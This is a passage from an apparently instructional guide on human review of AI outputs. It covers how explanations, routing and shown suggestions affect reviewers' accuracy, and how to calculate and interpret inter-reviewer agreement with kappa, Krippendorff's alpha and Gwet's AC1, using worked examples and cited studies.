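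Matschak and colleagues found that the explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But people who saw the system as more transparent also thought it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the decision, and both of these perceptions were associated with more negative consultations. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one.

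This experiment randomized only whether participants saw explanations, not their trust or sense of responsibility. People who trusted the AI more may therefore have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about prices. Still, the link between perceived responsibility and deference matches the one in the teacher experiment described earlier.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation is most likely to help a reviewer when checking it is easier than doing the task. Suppose a model recommends refusing an insurance claim because clause 14 of the policy excludes flood damage. The reviewer can open the policy at clause 14, read two sentences and look up the cause of the damage in the file. This is much quicker than reading all 40 pages of the policy, and if the clause says something else, the reviewer will easily see the mistake.

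Now suppose the model recommends refusing the claim because "the pattern of damage and the claimant's history are consistent with fraud." The reviewer would have to investigate the claim from scratch to find out whether this is true. But the explanation sounds reasonable, so the reviewer may accept it without investigating. Feature weights often have the same problem. A reviewer who learns that a price estimate depended mainly on floor area still doesn't know whether the estimate is right.

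Suppose, in the running example, that an explanation pointing to the relevant clause raises the accuracy of the reviewer's checks from 80 to 95 percent, while the reviewer still examines 300 of the 1,000 answers. The improvement is larger if the explanation also makes checking fast enough for the reviewer to examine every answer. A persuasive explanation that the reviewer cannot check might instead raise the share of answers accepted without checking from 70 to 85 percent.

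| Explanation | Wrong answers caught (of 100) | Right answers spoiled (of 900) | Final answers right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 54 | 870 |
| Easy to check, 300 examined | 28.5 | 13.5 | 915 |
| Easy to check, all examined | 95 | 45 | 950 |
| Persuasive but hard to check | 12 | 27 | 885 |

In the last row, the catch rate halves, but the total improves because this reviewer interferes less. An organization that measured only the total would conclude that the explanations had made its reviewers better.

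Links to sources seem to be a good kind of explanation because a reviewer can open them, though an accurate source may not apply to the case. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy was 70.8 percent without the model and 82.6 percent with it. When they had been right alone and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 51.0 to 78.4), so they gave up a right answer in roughly a third of these cases despite having the sources. This comparison does not show whether they would have done so more often without the citations.

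To reveal errors, an explanation must also omit or misstate the necessary evidence when the answer is wrong. A model that cites a real clause for every refusal but misses the exceptions in the next paragraph will pass a quick check each time. Before relying on explanations, a team can take some answers it knows are wrong and see whether a reviewer could tell from the explanation and the evidence it cites.

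### Routing doubtful answers to people

*Routing* predicts which answers are wrong and uses that prediction to decide which ones a person sees. The two-model arrangement described earlier is a simple form of routing that treats disagreement between the models as a sign of possible error. A more elaborate version scores every answer and sends the lowest-scoring ones to a reviewer.

Megagon's *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* describes a system in which a language model labels each text and explains its choice. A second model, the verifier, scores how likely each label is to be right, and people relabel the texts with the lowest scores. The verifier uses 150 features of the text, label and explanation, such as the text's readability and the probability the language model gave its label. It identified wrong labels better than a method that used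 only the language model's probabilities.

Megagon's researchers also tested whether seeing the model's label and explanation helped people relabel the texts accurately. Participants saw the text alone, with the model's label, or with both the label and the explanation. In one task, which used a dataset of sentence pairs called SNLI, they were most accurate with both. In the other, identifying a text's stance, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

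More help improved accuracy when the model was right, but seeing a wrong label made people less accurate, and adding the explanation did not change this. The better the verifier is, the more of the labels sent to reviewers are wrong, so the case for hiding them is stronger. A team that routes items this way should start by having reviewers label them without seeing the model's labels, unless its own tests show that the labels help.

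When labels are yes/no and a blind reviewer's answer is final, routing answers to that reviewer is worthwhile only if the share of wrong answers in the queue is higher than the reviewer's error rate. For example, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time does more harm than good if fewer than 20 percent of the routed answers are wrong.

Suppose a verifier sends the 200 lowest-scoring answers in the running example to this reviewer, and 60 of them are wrong. The reviewer corrects 48 of the 60 and changes 28 of the 140 right answers to wrong ones. The result is 920 right answers, compared with 870 under the approve-or-reject arrangement, and routing takes 200 human judgments instead of 300.

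### Confident errors

The verifier gives the other 40 wrong answers a high score, so they never reach a person. Even a perfect reviewer could therefore catch only 60 percent of this system's errors.

These errors are unlikely to be random. A model tends to have low confidence on unusual or ambiguous items, but its confidence may be high when it has learned a wrong rule. For example, a claims model that has learned to treat a certain postcode as fraudulent can reject every honest claim from that postcode with high confidence. The error then harms the same people each time, and no reviewer sees their files.

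When reviewers see only the answers that a verifier scores low, their corrections include no wrong answers that it scored high. A team that uses only those corrections to improve the verifier therefore gives it no examples of the errors it missed. The team may also see few mistakes after review and conclude that the whole system works well, although it has measured only the answers that people reviewed.

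The remedy is to also send reviewers a random sample of the high-scoring answers, without marking them as high-scoring. In the example, 40 of the 800 unreviewed answers (5 percent) are wrong. A sample of 60 would contain three of them on average, which is enough to show that confident errors exist but not to measure how common they are. The sample should also include enough items from each important group or category, since a small overall sample could easily miss a wrong rule that affects one postcode. Where a single missed error could cause serious harm, a high score does not justify leaving an answer unreviewed.

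### Comparing the measures

None of the experiments above supports using a warning or an explanation as the main safeguard. Routing is most useful when reviewers have little time, provided they also see a sample of the outputs not routed to them. A team can combine these measures, but it should add them one at a time if it wants to know which ones work.

| Measure | Effect on the catch rate | Effect on the false rejection rate | Strength of evidence |
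|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Higher by about 12 points in one experiment and 3 in another | No clear change in an easy task | Moderate for a small benefit; Vicente and Matute did not test professionals |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Probably higher | Unknown | Limited; one trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) with planted errors |
| Step-by-step reasoning, compared with a bare diagnosis | About the same | Probably lower | Limited; Spitzer and colleagues had few wrong diagnoses to study |
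| List of five diagnoses, compared with a bare diagnosis | Much lower | Possibly higher | Limited, from the same experiment |
| Explanation by features | Opposing effects | No comparable effects on accepting right advice | Weak on the causes; Matschak and colleagues did not vary trust or responsibility at random |
| Explanation that is easy to check | Should be higher | Should be lower | Mainly reasoning; no direct test among these studies |
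| Routing by predicted error, with blind relabeling | Cannot exceed the share of errors routed to people | Zero for answers that no one sees; depends on the reviewer for the rest | Moderate that a verifier can find doubtful labels, from Megagon; little on confident errors |

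## Calculating agreement between reviewers

One person's label makes a better reference answer if another competent person would have given the same one. To check this, a team can have at least two reviewers label the same items and calculate how often they agree. However, common agreement coefficients can give very different results for the same labels when one label is rare, as rejections usually are in the review of AI outputs.

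### Procedure

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the review will cover. A sample of doubtful outputs would contain more errors than the whole queue, and this alone can change the result.
2. Have at least two reviewers label every item blind and without seeing each other's labels, since a shared suggestion can raise agreement.
3. Count how often each combination of labels occurs and put the counts in a table.
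4. Choose a coefficient that suits the type of label and the number of reviewers, preferably before looking at the results.
5. Calculate a confidence interval and report it with the coefficient and the table.

Suppose two reviewers, both more accurate than the one in the running example, work blind and answer 200 yes/no questions of the same kind. An answer that matches the model's counts as accepting the output, and one that doesn't counts as rejecting it.

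| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 170 | 12 | 182 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **Total** | 182 | 18 | 200 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the number of items on which the reviewers agree, divided by the number of items:

(170 + 6) / 200 = 0.88, or 88 percent

Some of this agreement could be due to chance. The University of York's teaching page *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel of observers who judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of observers agreed on 60 to 82.5 percent of cases. But two observers who each chose 80 percent of the operations at random and called them appropriate would agree on 68 percent of them all (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

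Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as the actual reviewers did. Each reviewer in the table accepts 182 of 200 outputs, or 91 percent, and rejects the other 9 percent.

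- Both accept by chance: 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.8281
- Both reject by chance: 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081
- Chance agreement: 0.8281 + 0.0081 = 0.8362
- Kappa: (0.88 − 0.8362) / (1 − 0.8362) = 0.0438 / 0.1638 = 0.27

The reviewers' agreement could have exceeded the level expected by chance by at most 16.4 percentage points. It exceeded that level by 4.4 points, which is 27 percent of the maximum.

### Krippendorff's alpha

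Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For two reviewers and two labels, with none missing, this becomes:

alpha = 1 − (number of labels − 1) × (number of split items) / (acceptances × rejections)

The two reviewers gave 400 labels in total, of which 364 were acceptances and 36 were rejections. They split on 24 items.

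alpha = 1 − (399 × 24) / (364 × 36) = 1 − 9,576 / 13,104 = 0.27

Alpha and kappa are almost equal here because both reviewers rejected the same number of outputs. If the first reviewer had made all 24 of the lone rejections, that reviewer would have rejected 30 outputs and the other only 6. Alpha would still be 0.27, because it pools the labels of both reviewers, but kappa would rise to 0.30, because it uses each reviewer's own label frequencies. A reader couldn't tell from either number that one reviewer had rejected five times as many outputs as the other.

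### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed the AC1 coefficient, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet assumes that reviewers guess on some items and label the rest correctly, so only the guesses can produce agreement by chance.

Nobody can see which labels were guesses, so he estimates how many there were from how evenly the reviewers used the two labels. When a label correctly applies to very few or nearly all of the outputs, he takes an even split between the labels as a sign of guessing. In the table, rejections make up 9 percent of the labels.

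- Estimated share of items on which someone guessed: 4 × 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.3276
- Chance agreement, if a guess leads to agreement half the time: 0.3276 / 2 = 0.1638
- AC1: (0.88 − 0.1638) / (1 − 0.1638) = 0.7162 / 0.8362 = 0.86

With more than two categories, chance agreement is the sum of π × (1 − π) over all categories, divided by one less than the number of categories. For each category, π is the share of all assigned labels that fall in it.

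The choice of coefficient matters little when both labels are common. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, gives an example in which two raters divided 100 subjects fairly evenly between two categories. They agreed on 75 percent of the subjects, with a kappa of 0.51 and an AC1 of 0.50.

### Agreement on rejections

None of these coefficients shows how often the reviewers reject the same outputs. For that, a team can calculate the agreement specific to rejections:

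2 × (both reject) / (first reviewer's rejections + second reviewer's rejections) = 12 / (18 + 18) = 0.33

When one of these reviewers rejected an output, the other rejected it only a third of the time. The same calculation for acceptances gives 340 / 364, or 93 percent. Most of the 88 percent overall agreement therefore comes from outputs that both reviewers accepted.

### Why rare rejections lower kappa

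Now suppose that both reviewers accept 88 of the 200 outputs, both reject 88, and each rejects 12 that the other accepts. They still agree on 88 percent, but chance agreement falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76.

Both tables contain 24 disagreements. Two people judging 200 outputs at random would disagree on about 100 if they each rejected half, but on only about 33 if they each rejected 9 percent. So 24 disagreements is a good result in the first case and not much better than chance in the second. Kappa falls when rejections are rare because it compares the observed disagreements with the number expected by chance, which is then smaller.

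The same answers can produce both kappa values. The reviewers answered yes/no questions, and the table records only whether their answers matched the model's. If the model answered yes to half of the questions in each cell, the reviewers' answers form the balanced table: both say yes to 88 questions, both say no to 88, and they disagree on 24. Kappa is then 0.76 for their answers and 0.27 for their acceptances and rejections.

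The higher value measures whether the reviewers give the same answers to the questions, and the lower value measures whether they find the same errors in the model's work. Readers of "reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.76" need to know which value this is.

### Reviews of Nature-family papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists check criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews, and AI systems wrote the others. For 27 of the papers, a second expert independently judged the same criticisms, 908 in total. The experts judged, among other things, whether the main point of each criticism was correct and clearly stated.

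| | Human-written criticisms | AI-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Number judged by two experts | 568 | 340 |
| Both experts said "correct" | 470 | 273 |
| Experts split | 87 | 42 |
| Both said "incorrect" | 11 | 25 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Agreement specific to "incorrect" | 20% | 54% |

Kim and colleagues published the three overall measures. The counts and the last row follow from their other figures. Only criticisms that both experts called correct have two ratings on the next question, significance, and there were 470 and 273 of those. Kappa and AC1 recalculated from these counts match the published values.

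Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between kappa and AC1 to the rarity of "incorrect" ratings and use AC1 as their main measure. Rarity does explain much of the gap. Only about 10 percent of the ratings for human-written criticisms were "incorrect," so 84.7 percent agreement is barely above the 82.7 percent expected by chance.

But the experts agreed less often about which human-written criticisms were incorrect, as the last row shows, even though AC1 is about the same for both kinds of criticism. When one expert called an AI-written criticism incorrect, the other agreed more than half the time, compared with only one time in five for human-written criticisms. The experts rated AI-written criticisms "incorrect" somewhat more often, in about 14 percent of ratings, but this explains only part of the difference in kappa. If they had agreed on 87.6 percent of the human-written criticisms, as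 they did for the AI-written ones, kappa would have been 0.29, still well below the 0.47 for AI-written criticisms.

The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement. Experts had to choose "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt, and they had no training session to agree on how much doubt counted. The AI systems had to state a main point and support it with quotations, but the human reviewers wrote more freely, so the two experts may sometimes have interpreted a human-written criticism differently.

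The results do not invalidate comparisons of average correctness, since experts who disagree about individual criticisms can still be equally strict on average. But a single expert's list of incorrect criticisms is unreliable, especially for human-written criticisms.

### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Critics of kappa object that it can change even when the reviewers' accuracy does not. For example, two reviewers who are each right about 93.6 percent of the time, on both correct and incorrect outputs, and who err independently will agree on 88 percent of outputs, whatever share of the queue is correct.

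| Share of outputs that are wrong | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 3% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 88% | 0.11 | 0.86 |

A manager who compared kappas would conclude that reviewers were worse in the departments with better models. Gwet's explanation is that kappa treats every item as one the reviewers might have agreed on by luck, although careful reviewers guess on only a few.

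He tested this by simulating raters who classified cases of which 95 percent were positive. When each rater guessed on 5 percent of the cases, the average kappa was 32 to 39 percent below the true reliability, depending on the sample size, while AC1 was less than 1 percent below it. But the simulated raters behaved as his theory assumes, either knowing the right answer or choosing between the two labels with equal probability. Real reviewers can also be confident and wrong, like the physicians who accepted plausible but mistaken diagnoses in the experiments described earlier.

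The handbook chapter also cites *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) as showing that AC1 largely overcomes kappa's limitations. The paper compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. Gwet co-wrote it, so it is not an independent endorsement of AC1.

The objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when reviewers are bad at finding the rare cases. In an example Gwet uses, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both call 118 people positive, and they disagree on the other seven. The raters agree on 94.4 percent of people, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers it obvious that reliability is high. But the raters never agreed on a negative case, so if the purpose was to find the negatives, the example provides no evidence that they can.

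Rubber-stamping makes the problem worse. Two reviewers who never open a file and each reject 9 percent of outputs at random would agree on about 84 percent of them. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.80, not far below the 0.86 for the reviewers in the 200-output table. If both accepted everything, AC1 would be 1, and kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero.

This happens because, as rejections become rarer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises toward 1 while AC1's falls toward 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this problem, notes that AC1's estimate cannot exceed 0.5. In the 200-output table, kappa's estimate is 0.8362 and AC1's is 0.1638.

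Neither coefficient can show which view of the reviewers is right. The 200-output table is what one would expect, on average, in either of these situations:

| | Few errors, good reviewers | More errors, weaker reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs among the 200 | 6 | 20 |
| Each reviewer's catch rate | 94% | 53% |
| Each reviewer's false rejection rate | 6% | 4% |

This assumes the reviewers make their mistakes independently. In the first situation, the reviewers are good at the job, but most of their rejections are false alarms because so many of the outputs are right, so a kappa of 0.27 understates how good they are. In the second, each reviewer misses almost half of the errors in the outputs, and an AC1 of 0.86 makes them look much better than they are. Reference answers are the only way to tell the two situations apart.

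AC1 should therefore not be reported alone when the review is meant to catch rare errors, and a low kappa is a reason to examine the disagreements before blaming the reviewers. The best solution is to report the full table. From its four counts, readers can calculate any of the coefficients and see whether one reviewer is stricter and how many outputs both rejected. The table takes up little more space than a coefficient and makes the choice between kappa and AC1 much less important. For more than two labels, it needs a row and a column for each.

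### Ordered labels, more reviewers and numerical scores

The coefficients above treat all disagreements as equally serious, and all but alpha were introduced here for two reviewers. Other kinds of data need a different version.

| Labels | Reviewers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Categories without an order | Two | Kappa, alpha or AC1 |
| Ordered categories | Two | Weighted kappa or alpha for ordered data |
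| Categories without an order | Three or more, the same number for each item | Fleiss' kappa, alpha or AC1 |
| Any of these, with some labels missing | Two or more | Alpha |
| Numerical scores | Two or more | Intraclass correlation or alpha for numerical data |

*Weighted kappa* is for labels such as low, medium and high risk, where choosing "medium" instead of "high" is a smaller disagreement than choosing "low." Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced it to give partial credit for near misses. Each disagreement receives a weight, and the formula becomes:

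weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement) / (weighted chance disagreement)

With squared weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement; with linear weights, it counts twice as much. The choice affects the result, so a team should make it in advance and report it.

Krippendorff shows that alpha can change with how the values are interpreted, even when the observers' answers stay the same. In his example, four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items, with some values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. It rises because most of the disagreements are between neighboring values, which count for less when the order matters.

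*Fleiss' kappa* handles three or more reviewers. Joseph Fleiss developed it in 1971 from Scott's pi, a coefficient that resembles kappa but pools the reviewers' label frequencies. Each item's score is the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If two of three reviewers reject an output and the third accepts it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average score over all items is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared label frequencies. When 10 percent of the labels are rejections, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Rare labels therefore lower Fleiss' kappa and alpha, as they do Cohen's kappa.

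The *intraclass correlation* measures agreement between numerical scores, such as essay grades or estimates of the percentage of tumor cells. Roughly, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between reviewers or random error. If one teacher gives every essay exactly 10 points less than another, a version that measures consistency is 1, because the gaps between essays are the same for both teachers. A version that measures absolute agreement is lower, and is the right choice if either teacher's grade could become the label of record.

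The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the items vary. Suppose that the teachers are equally strict and that the random error in their grades has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true quality of the essays has a standard deviation of 15 points, the coefficient is 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.90. In a class of similar students, where true quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the coefficient is 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.50, although the teachers grade just as precisely.

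### Verbal scales

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977):

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but still recommended them as a useful guide. Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. In his textbook *Content Analysis*, he advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800.

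These numbers are conventions. They are not based on the harm that a wrong label causes, which differs between a spam filter and a cancer diagnosis. They are also not adjusted for how common each label is. The reviewers in the table above who are right 93.6 percent of the time have "substantial" agreement when half of the outputs are wrong and "slight" agreement when 1 percent are. This is one reason to be careful about using a cut-off as a pass mark for a set of labels.

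Applying the Landis and Koch labels to coefficients other than kappa adds to the confusion. Agreement in the 200-output table is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Kim and colleagues use the labels for AC1, so they describe agreement on correctness as "almost perfect" even though the experts agreed on only 20 percent of the "incorrect" verdicts for human-written criticisms. The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the labels to AC1 because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

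A small change in the labels can also move kappa into a different descriptive category. If both reviewers in the 200-output table had rejected four of the outputs they disagreed on, two that only the first reviewer rejected and two that only the second rejected, kappa would have risen from 0.27 ("fair") to 0.44 ("moderate"). AC1 would have risen only from 0.86 to 0.88.

### Sample size and the confidence interval

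A different sample of 200 outputs would have given a different table, and a 95 percent confidence interval shows how much the coefficient might vary as a result. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the coefficient. Gwet gives formulas for the standard errors, and most statistical software can calculate them. With his formulas, kappa in the 200-output table has a standard error of 0.108 and an interval from 0.06 to 0.48, while AC1 has a standard error of 0.031 and an interval from 0.80 to 0.92.

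The *jackknife* is simpler to program and needs no special formula. It leaves out each of the 200 outputs in turn and recalculates the coefficient from the other 199. It then sums the squared differences between these 200 results and their average, multiplies the sum by 199/200 and takes the square root to get the standard error.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many items. This table assumes the same proportions of acceptances, rejections and disagreements at each size:

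| Outputs | Expected joint rejections | Interval for kappa (0.27) | Interval for AC1 (0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.98 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| 800 | 24 | 0.16 to 0.37 | 0.83 to 0.89 |

Estimating kappa to within 0.10 either way would take about 900 outputs. Even the wide interval for 50 outputs is probably too narrow, because the variance formula for kappa underestimates uncertainty in small samples. In Gwet's simulations with 20 cases, the formula gave on average about a fifth of the true variance.

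AC1 has narrower intervals than kappa because it depends mostly on the many outputs that both reviewers accept, while kappa is very sensitive to the few that at least one rejects. The narrower intervals therefore do not mean that AC1 contains more information about rejections. Agreement on rejections remains uncertain because there are so few of them. At least one reviewer rejected 30 of the 200 outputs, and both rejected 6 of those. A standard interval for 6 out of 30 runs from about 10 to 37 percent, which corresponds to a specific agreement on rejections of 17 to 54 percent.

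The number of items a team needs therefore depends on how rare rejections are. In the balanced table, also with 200 outputs, the interval for kappa is 0.67 to 0.85, less than half as wide as in the original table. A sample size taken from another project may be far too small. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, took its minimum of 59 cases from a published sample-size table. Under that table's assumptions, 59 cases gave a 90 percent chance of detecting a kappa different from 0.50. With 59 outputs like those in our original table, a team could expect fewer than two joint rejections and an interval for kappa from about −0.12 to 0.66.

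If rejections are very rare, a team can sample more of the outputs that are likely to be wrong. This gives a better estimate of how well the reviewers agree on such outputs, but the kappa for that sample will not apply to the whole queue. The team should report how it chose the sample or, if it knows the selection rates, weight the results to match the queue.

The usual intervals also assume that the items are independent. The 908 criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues came from only 27 papers, and an expert who misunderstood a paper could have misjudged several criticisms of it. The usual formula would then give too narrow an interval. Leaving out one paper at a time, instead of one criticism, would account for this.

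Adding more items cannot make up for having too few reviewers. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual formulas account for the choice of items but not the choice of reviewers. The interval from 0.06 to 0.48 therefore describes how these two reviewers might agree on other outputs from the same queue. An organization with thirty reviewers would need to sample more of them to learn how well any two are likely to agree.

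## Judging what an agreement score can justify

Two reviewers may agree because each worked out the right answer or because both accepted the same suggestion from the model. If they have seen the model's answers, their agreement can rise even as they check less.

### How a shared suggestion raises agreement

Suppose that two reviewers like the one in the running example answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. When they work blind, each is right 80 percent of the time, and they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

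0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68 percent

Yes and no are equally common, so chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36.

Now both reviewers see the model's answers, and each accepts 70 percent of them without checking. How often they agree depends on who checks.

| | Share of questions | How often they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Neither checks | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 100% |
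| One checks | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | 74% |
| Both check | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 68% |

A reviewer's own judgment matches the model's answer 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Overall agreement is therefore 86.2 percent (0.49 + 0.42 × 0.74 + 0.09 × 0.68), and kappa doubles to 0.72.

The model also appears more accurate when the reviewer has seen its answers. Suppose its true accuracy is 90 percent. If a team treats one reviewer's blind labels as reference answers, the model scores only 74 percent, because the reviewer's mistakes count against it. If the reviewer has seen the model's answers, the score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 92.2 percent.

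| Answers accepted without checking | Agreement between reviewers | Kappa | Model's measured accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 0.36 | 74% | 80% |
| 40% | 76% | 0.52 | 84.4% | 48% |
| 70% | 86.2% | 0.72 | 92.2% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |

These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, that each skips questions at random, and that seeing the model's answer does not affect the judgments they do make. If both skipped the same 700 questions, perhaps because those came last in the queue, their agreement would be even higher, at 90.4 percent.

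In this example, the final labels also improve, from 80 to 87 percent right, because the model is more accurate than the reviewers. But if the model were right on only 60 percent of questions, agreement would still rise, from 68 to 79 percent, while the accuracy of each reviewer's labels would fall from 80 to 66 percent. Higher agreement among reviewers who have seen the same suggestion is therefore no evidence that their labels are better.

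Blind labels are more informative than assisted ones. If two equally accurate reviewers err independently and both answers are equally common, kappa equals (2 × accuracy − 1) squared. A kappa of 0.36 then implies that each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, and a 74 percent match with the model implies that the model is right 90 percent of the time. Both estimates are correct. The same calculation with the assisted labels would give an accuracy of 93 percent for the reviewers and 99.6 percent for the model.

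### Suggested themes for conversation quotes

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether real annotators show this pattern. It used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources during the pandemic, and 200 from conversations in Boston about problems in marginalized communities. Five crowdworkers labeled each quote with the themes that applied, choosing from 20 for New York or 41 for Boston. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

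Each annotator worked under only one of these conditions:

| Quotes | What annotators saw | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|---|
| New York | No suggestions | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4's labels, listed under the quote | 78.0 |
| New York | The same list, described as coming from AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4's labels, already highlighted among the options | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama 3.1's labels, listed under the quote | 91.1 |
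| Boston | No suggestions | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4's labels, listed under the quote | 84.4 |

These results come from the preprint, which gives the number of annotators as 410. The abstract that Schroeder and colleagues later published gives 350. The design requires exactly 350 if everyone labels 20 quotes, so the higher figure may include people who did not finish.

Annotators were no faster with the suggestions. Those who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which accounts for some of the extra time but probably not all of the 24 to 37 seconds that the listed suggestions added in New York. With the highlighted labels, the difference was only 12 seconds, so the time spent on the rating could hide a small saving.

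In the New York groups, annotators with suggestions reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers, but they did no better than the others on test questions. Those questions were easy (nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on the answers), so they would not have revealed a subtle change in understanding. The preprint is inconsistent about whether confidence rose in Boston.

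The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. This table shows how many of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes the annotators also chose:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

All five annotators agreed most often when the labels were already highlighted. With Llama's suggestions, the overlap at three of five was 65 percent.

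Schroeder and colleagues then scored both models as a developer might, using the annotators' majority labels as reference answers. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds labels that people did not choose or misses labels that they did. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against labels from people who worked without suggestions, but each model scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions. For one theme, the role of community organizations in building trust, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

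A majority vote does not remove this effect. In the running example, the majority answer of five blind reviewers would match the model's on 85 percent of questions. If all five had seen the model's answers, it would match on 99 percent.

The suggestions could also have changed the conclusions of a study based on these labels. Without suggestions, annotators found four quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest of the three personal motivations on the list. With GPT-4's listed suggestions, they found 19, and this motivation tied for second. A health department might plan a different campaign depending on which labels it used.

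Schroeder and colleagues call the higher scores inflated, which is right in the sense that nobody should use the 0.79 as an independent measure of the models' accuracy. But the experiment does not show which set of labels was better. Someone considering 20 possible themes for each quote can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The unassisted annotators agreed only weakly to moderately, so their majority label is not a very reliable reference answer. The participants were crowdworkers without special knowledge of these communities, and people with such knowledge might follow the suggestions less.

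### Parsers and video

An older experiment comes closer to showing what happens to quality. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied dependency parsing, in which an annotator marks which other word each word depends on, and how. Their five annotators were MIT students with months of training and practice. The team annotated the same 360 sentences from English learners' essays three times. For one version, a student annotated each sentence from scratch and a second student corrected the result. For the other two, students corrected the output of a program, the Turbo parser for one and the RBG parser for the other. The students making corrections did not know whether the original annotation came from a person or a program.

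The researchers then scored both parsers against each version.

| Reference answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, corrected | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human version, but each scored higher than the other against the version based on its own output. A company that compared two products this way would favor the one that produced the first draft. Each parser also scored somewhat higher against the other's version than against the human one, because the two share some errors and tendencies.

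Where the versions differed, a fifth student compared them without knowing their sources and preferred the human version in 57 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. The preference was 74 to 85 percent when a reviewer had approved something that only one parser had produced, and 52 to 58 percent when both parsers had given the same answer. This somewhat supports using disagreement between two models to find doubtful labels, as in the arrangement described earlier.

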